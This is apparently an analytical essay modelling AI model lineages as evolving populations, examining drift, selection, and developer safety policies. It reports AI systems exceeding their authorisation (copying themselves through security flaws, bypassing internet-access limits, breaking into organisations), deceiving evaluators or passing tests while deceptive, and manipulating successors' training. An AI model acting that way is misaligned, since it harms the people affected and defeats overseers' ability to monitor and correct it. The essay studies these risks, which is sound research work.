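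The breeder scenario already exists. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several of the paper's examples, including Promptbreeder, which improves prompts by repeated variation and selection, and AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. The main example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Self-copying programs competed there for memory and processor time, with no preset measure of success. Parasites evolved that skipped the computationally demanding copying steps and used their neighbors' code instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, and new parasites exploited the old ones.

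Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider the ecosystem scenario more dangerous, but do not think the breeder scenario is safe either. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which do not help an animal escape control, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help a system do so. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever helps a system evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore recommend that humans keep complete and centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems.

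The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) had already defended a more reassuring view in *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it becomes less so the more it is directed by intelligent agents. They compare AI development to domestication, because companies select AI systems for traits that customers want, which could include docility and obedience. In their view, even ruthless competition between companies therefore need not favor selfish systems. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

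*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by Boudry, continued the dispute in 2026 by objecting to the claim that current techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Müller and his co-authors cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as one such technique, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry replies that human-made coding benchmarks largely determine which agents reproduce, so humans are still the breeders.

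The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people control reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. They say this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares the situation to the history of dogs and crops, which thousands of independent breeders shaped without a central plan. Breeders with different aims produced many kinds of dogs, so he thinks a variety of selectors makes it less likely that all AI systems converge on one selfish type.

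Boudry's point about many breeders is the closest either side comes to discussing population size. Having many breeders raises N for the traits they select on, but if they all start from a few base models, it doesn't raise N for traits they never change. Drift can still be strong when breeders control reproduction, if there are few lineages. A farmer who keeps only two animals from each generation will lose some good traits by chance, however carefully he chooses.

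Boudry also argues that greater intelligence does not bring a desire to escape control. His example is chess computers, which have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves in a game. His more relevant argument is that developers retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception should lower a model's fitness.

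Boudry condensed his objections into a commentary in the *Proceedings*, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They argue that the breeding of AI by humans can go wrong because developers judge complex systems by their observed behavior, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. This also weakens the claim that deception lowers fitness, since developers can only select against deception they detect. A deceptive model that passes every test may be as fit as an honest one, or fitter.

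In their reply, Müller and colleagues also cite preprints from 2025 and 2026 reporting that AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and without authorization by exploiting security weaknesses. They acknowledge that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but say it makes a transition to an ecosystem possible. For evolution to occur, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and compete. Müller and colleagues base their case for acting now mainly on the precautionary principle that a lack of scientific certainty should not delay measures against serious or irreversible damage.

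Boudry accepts that some AI systems will probably reproduce in the wild, through accident or malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how close such a scenario is and how bad it would be.

The role of chance depends more on whether less safe models are fitter or less fit. If Hendrycks is right that they are fitter, selection alone would spread them. If Boudry is right that developers and customers select against them, they could spread only when selection fails, which can happen through drift.

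### Harris's model of self-designing AIs

Harris replaces the random mutations of biology with an infinite tree of possible programs, in which each program designs its successors. Humans do not control what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this is the program's fitness. If f(n) is the fitness of program n, and Q(m, n) is the probability that n designs m as its successor, then

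amount of m in the next generation = the sum over all n of Q(m, n) · f(n) · (amount of n now).

A program's share is its amount divided by the total. Each program has its own place on the tree, so evolution never returns to an earlier design.

In this model, a program's immediate fitness is a poor predictor of its long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. If each starts with one unit, A's lineage leads 2 to 1.5 after two generations. B's lineage leads 2.25 to 2 after three generations and makes up 95% of the total after ten.

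Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a lineage grows per generation in the long run. If Z(s) is the size of a program's lineage after s generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows.

The exponent is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes all of the descendant's. If two competing lineages have different exponents, the share of the one with the higher exponent goes to 100%.

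Fitness can fall forever if each program designs one successor that is slightly worse than itself, because there is no better alternative to select. Harris shows that this cannot happen under a condition he calls η-locking, in which every program has at least a fixed probability η (eta) of designing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself.

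Suppose η is 10% and no reachable program has a fitness above 2. Once a program with a fitness of 1.9 appears, its locked copies grow by a factor of 1.9 per generation. Programs that are not locked send at least a tenth of their offspring into locked lines, so as a group they grow by a factor of at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The locked copies therefore outgrow them, and also outgrow all locked lines with a fitness below 1.9. The same argument applies to any program closer to 2, so average fitness converges to 2. A weaker condition, that each program has at least probability η of designing a successor no less fit than itself, guarantees only a minimum rate of long-run growth. If fitness has no upper limit, unfit programs can repeatedly make up a large part of the population even with locking.

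High fitness is good for people only if fitter programs are also more useful. Harris considers a case where fitness is the sum of real capability and success at deceiving human evaluators. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, fitness reaches its maximum of 13 only when both are at their highest. Under locking, evolution therefore maximizes deception as well as capability. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment, which would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators. Programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests. The result assumes that the two contributions add up and that programs pass on each trait independently. The model also excludes communication between AI systems and the merging of code from different lineages.

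Harris's model has no drift. In his paper's review of biological theory, N is the number of possible genotypes, not the population size. The review allows the population size to vary, but only fitness and mutation affect each genotype's share. His model of AI likewise treats probabilities as exact proportions. If a program has a 10% chance of designing a locked copy, exactly a tenth of its offspring are locked copies. A real lineage with only one successor would have no locked copy 90% of the time, so a good design could disappear before it spread.

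The same assumption guarantees that the fitter lineage wins. If two types start with equal shares and constant fitnesses of 1 and 0.9, the worse type's share in Harris's model is about 0.5% after 50 generations and keeps falling. In a Moran population of four lineages, two of each type, the worse type has a 45% chance of taking over.

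## Could less safe models prevail by chance?

If only a few lineages compete and safety has little effect on which of them succeed, less safe models could end up as the only kind without being better at anything. One can reconstruct this argument from five premises:

1. Lineages replace one another, either because some disappear or because developers imitate each other.
2. Only a few lineages compete.
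3. Being less safe changes a lineage's fitness by less than about 1/N.
4. The competition lasts long enough for one type to take over.
5. The outcome is hard to reverse.

"Less safe" here means any heritable trait that some lineages have and others lack, such as shorter testing before release or a tendency to exceed the user's instructions. If all five premises hold, the less safe type's chance of prevailing is close to its starting share of the lineages.

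### Five lineages, two of them less safe

Suppose five lineages compete, two of them are less safe, and they replace one another as in the Moran model. The table applies the Moran formula to this case and to cases that start with one or three less safe lineages. In the table, r is the fitness of a less safe lineage relative to a safer one.

| Less safe lineages at the start | r = 0.9 | r = 1 (neutral) | r = 1.1 |
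|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Without chance, two less safe lineages out of five would always lose at r = 0.9 and always win at r = 1.1. With chance, they win 34% of the time at r = 0.9 and 46% at r = 1.1. Drift can therefore help the safer type as well as hurt it. If Hendrycks is right that competition favours less safe systems, and their advantage is 10%, the safer type still has a 54% chance of winning in a population this small.

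When the fitness difference is small, the starting number of less safe lineages matters more. If there are two, changing r from 1.1 to 0.9 lowers their chance of prevailing by 12 percentage points, while persuading one of the two developers to switch lowers it by 18 to 22 points, depending on r. Fitness largely decides the outcome only when the difference is large. Two less safe lineages win 10% of the time if they leave half as many successors as their rivals, and 77% if they leave twice as many.

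### Imitation

Competition could take a long time to eliminate any developer, but imitation can spread a trait while all of them survive. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and that 11 others adopted similar ones within about two and a half years. These companies adopted the frameworks deliberately, so the example shows that a safety practice can spread by imitation, but not that it can spread by chance.

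In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. The company does not promise to delay a model to do so. Cheap safeguards should therefore spread more easily than expensive ones. Imitation can also work against safety. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's latest revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

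### Niches

Lineages would not replace one another if each had customers that the others could not serve. Some survive without leading. Chinese developers continue to release new models, although Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones.

In a small population, however, niches have to be strong to preserve both types for long. Suppose each type does better when it is rare, so that a lone lineage among five leaves twice as many successors as each of the others, and two lineages of the same type each leave 26% more than each of the other three. If two of the five lineages are less safe at the start, one type still takes over after about 21 replacement steps on average, compared with about 15 if the types are equally fit. If a lone lineage instead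 leaves ten times as many successors as each of its rivals, and this advantage shrinks in the same way when its type is more common, the average rises to about 85 steps.

Even strong niches protect safety only if success in them depends on safety. Customers who insist on strict safeguards give safer lineages an advantage that grows as those lineages become scarce. But if one developer specialises in coding and another in consumer chat, both can survive while copying each other's shortened safety tests.

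### Whether safety helps or hurts a lineage

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development or deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor reported that an executive had told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." In the revised policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the field's pace and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. In the model's terms, Anthropic expected a lineage that paused alone to have lower fitness than its rivals.

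This is evidence of what one developer believes about r, not a measurement of it. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen," and the company benefits commercially from being free to continue. Williams and Freund add that the old pledge allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards, and that the revision did not weaken any existing safeguards. The change is therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary safety work disadvantages a developer.

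In September, however, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor and a tendency to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI thus selected against a less safe variant before it reached any customers.

The decision also shows why selection might sometimes favour such a variant. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Customers might have preferred the more persistent model, at least until it took an action they had not asked for.

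One shelved model is also limited evidence that developers reliably remove unsafe variants. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer doing so. OpenAI was under scrutiny because its models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face in July. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also left its lineage in place, because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, which the UK's AI Security Institute found more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

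In November, without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next model from November to January. Mathur reports that no safety incident prompted the decision and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei said the delay could get longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

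Amodei described the delays as costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But Anthropic's shares rose on the news, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to ruin the company, but Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and a share price reflects much more than how many successors a model lineage will have.

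To estimate roughly how much such delays could matter, suppose that a less safe lineage produces a major new model every 26 weeks, while a safer one takes six weeks longer each time. The less safe lineage then produces 23% more models, slightly above the 1/N threshold of 20% for five lineages. If every other influence on fitness were equal, two less safe lineages out of the five would take over in 53% of cases, compared with 40% if they were neutral. But Anthropic has announced only one delay, and a later model might also be better.

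The sign of s may depend on the kind of safety. Users suffer when a model misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so a developer has a commercial reason to remove these faults if it can detect them. Pausing development or protecting model weights from theft mainly benefits people who are not customers, so a developer gets little return on these measures unless regulators, investors or rivals reward them. Both Anthropic's fear of falling behind and OpenAI's decision to shelve a model would then be reasonable, and a lineage could be safer than its rivals in one way and less safe in another.

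Neither company's decision gives a value for s. If safety changes fitness by 10% or less in either direction, the less safe type's chance of prevailing in the example stays between 34% and 46%. The premise that safety has little effect on fitness is therefore plausible for many traits, but a long unilateral pause could easily make it false.

### A race experiment

A laboratory game can show how people respond to competitive pressure, which is harder to isolate in company decisions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online participants who each played a company developing a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 people.

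In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player's company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player whose company had gone further won a prize of 100 units of experimental currency, and tied players split it.

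Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose all the earnings from it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing the earnings.

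The data supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The findings about competition need confirmation because they come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing these results.

The rival's previous move was the most consistent predictor in the main analyses. In the fullest models, a player who had just chosen Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe.

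The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind was associated with 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) and 27% higher odds in the other (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the relationship weakened or reversed. A simpler model without these interactions gave no evidence that falling behind increased unsafe choices, and its estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the associations are not necessarily causal, because each move depends on the whole history of the race.

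They then built an evolutionary model in which simulated players copy strategies that earn more. Two of its four strategies always make the same choice. The other two start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. With the mutation rate fixed at 5%, the model fitted the experiment best when the intensity of selection was 0.01, compared with 2 in their reference case. At 0.01, a player who meets another earning ten units more copies the other's strategy 52% of the time, so success has only a slight influence on each decision.

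This "weak selection" does not mean that drift dominates. The reference case implies a population of 100 simulated players. If one strategy always earned ten units less than another, N|s| would be about 10 even at the weaker intensity, and a single copy of the worse strategy would be about 1/2,000 as likely to take over as a neutral one. The high mutation rate causes much of the noise in the fitted model because it keeps bringing back every strategy.

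The experiment studied people's choices, not the replacement of lineages, since no player could disappear from a race or leave successors. The value of 0.01 describes how simulated players copy strategies in this game, so it cannot be used as the strength of selection among AI developers. Every race also had only two competitors, the average race lasted fewer than ten rounds, and the participants did not run AI companies.

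If developers respond to rivals as the participants did, one developer could cut a precaution and the others would follow because they had seen it happen. A less safe practice could then spread without drift or any difference in fitness. The Moran model treats each replacement as a separate chance event, so it would understate how quickly several lineages could change type together.

### How long the competition would have to last

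In the Moran model, if two of five equally fit lineages are less safe, one type takes over after 14.6 steps on average. On average, only six of these steps change the number of less safe lineages, because a lineage often replaces another of its own type. After ten steps, both types still exist in 52% of cases.

The length of a step in calendar time depends on what counts as a replacement. One option is to count a step each time a new model takes the lead in capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks the leading model with an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The 17 models that led between February 2024 and June 2026 did so for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days. By this count, a takeover would take about two years.

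This clock probably runs too fast. Epoch AI counts models, so a developer that overtakes its own earlier model registers as a change. OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1 led for a total of 194 days. The count also includes changes based on differences too small to be statistically significant. More importantly, a developer that loses the lead does not disappear. OpenAI lost it to Anthropic in February 2024 and had it back by September. If one lineage replaced another only once a year, a takeover would take about 15 years.

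Conditions are unlikely to remain the same for that long. Anthropic delayed a model nine months after dropping its pause pledge. But small changes in r do not undermine the argument. If r varies between 0.9 and 1.1 during the competition, however often or irregularly, two less safe lineages still have a 34% to 46% chance of prevailing. A change that affects all the lineages at once, such as a law requiring the same tests of everyone, would matter much more, as would a large rise in the number of competitors.

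### What more competitors would change

Adding competitors weakens drift, which helps the safer type if selection favours it and hurts it if selection favours the less safe type. The less safe type starts with a 40% share throughout the table.

| Number of lineages | Less safe at the start | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
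| 20 | 8 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

A policy that encourages new developers could therefore make safer models more likely to prevail or almost certain to lose, depending on the sign of s. Going from five lineages to ten changes their chance of prevailing by only 6 percentage points in either direction. Large differences appear only with many more lineages than compete at the frontier today.

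With so few competitors, whether a new entrant is safe matters more than how much its arrival weakens drift. If all lineages are equally fit, adding a sixth to the five lowers the less safe type's chance of taking over from 40% to 33% if the newcomer is safe, and raises it to 50% if it is not. More competitors also make a takeover by either type slower. With ten equally fit lineages, four of them less safe, it takes about 63 steps on average instead of 15.

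These comparisons hold r constant, but the number of rivals may change r. A developer with many close competitors may lose more customers during a delay than one with a long lead. Part of Anthropic's policy depends on its lead. When it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. It says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too.

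### Deliberate choices

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers and governments can change the risk through their choices. This is a good reason not to treat 34% or 46% as a forecast. But chance still affects the competition, because a failed training run, a lawsuit or a rival's lucky discovery can decide which lineages succeed.

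A developer's choices can also depend on what other developers choose. Anthropic's policy contains a second commitment, which applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make strong arguments that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying its own models as needed until it could. If other developers adopted similar rules, safety would become less of a disadvantage as it became more common, as in the coordination games discussed earlier.

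Suppose that whichever type has a majority of the five lineages leaves 20% more successors per lineage than the other. Less safe models would then take over 38% of the time if they started with two lineages, and 62% of the time if they started with three. If the majority type left twice as many successors per lineage, the probabilities would be 30% and 70%. Conditional commitments therefore help safety if most developers are already careful, and one developer's decision can determine which type has the majority.

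### Whether a takeover could be reversed

In the Moran model, a type that has disappeared returns only by mutation, but developers can restore a practice on purpose. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It dropped the pause pledge in February 2026, clarified in April that it might still pause in cases its new commitments did not cover, and announced a delay in November. Such safety policies are easy to reverse, at least while the company has the staff and money to carry them out.

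If the less safe type can return as easily as the safer one, neither wins permanently. The time-share formula for genetic load then implies that five lineages with r = 0.9 would spend 40% of the time with the less safe type.

Some changes would be much harder to undo. A developer cannot recall open weights after people have downloaded them. A trait in one model may also influence the next. Anthropic's policy describes the risk that AI systems used extensively within AI companies could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence developers use to judge safety. A trait that led to such manipulation would tend to preserve itself, and developers might not know there was anything to reverse.

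Anthropic announced in November that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News. The wait would help only if the company's tests detect a safety problem in that time. Mint describes a September incident at OpenAI in which the monitoring system took 15 minutes to flag an agent that had bypassed limits on its internet access, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A model that behaved well during testing would not trigger such a warning.

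### Losing fitness and harming people

Fitness measures how many successors a lineage leaves, not how much it harms people. Anthropic's policy requires classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. A developer that removed such classifiers might lose few customers, since hardly any want that help, but the change could contribute to a catastrophe. A model that refuses many harmless requests could lose far more customers while harming almost nobody. If both traits had r = 0.9 and started in two of five lineages, each would have a 34% chance of taking over, even though one was much more dangerous.

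The race experiment has the same limitation, since its setbacks fell only on the player who took the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han note that many real safety failures also harm other actors or society as a whole. A lineage can therefore prosper because the harm from its failures falls on other people. The drift load from earlier sections would measure how much less competitive the winning lineages were, so it could be zero even if the public were much worse off.

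One less safe lineage among five may also be enough to cause an accident without taking over, even if it disappears a year later. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases disclosed in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations. Several of the break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests. These companies are four of the five American developers counted earlier.

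The incidents differed in cause and severity, so they do not prove that the four lineages share a single trait. But developers train models in similar ways and could produce the same fault independently. If every lineage has the same fault, selection among them cannot make it more or less common, and adding competitors that train their models in the same way would not help to remove it.
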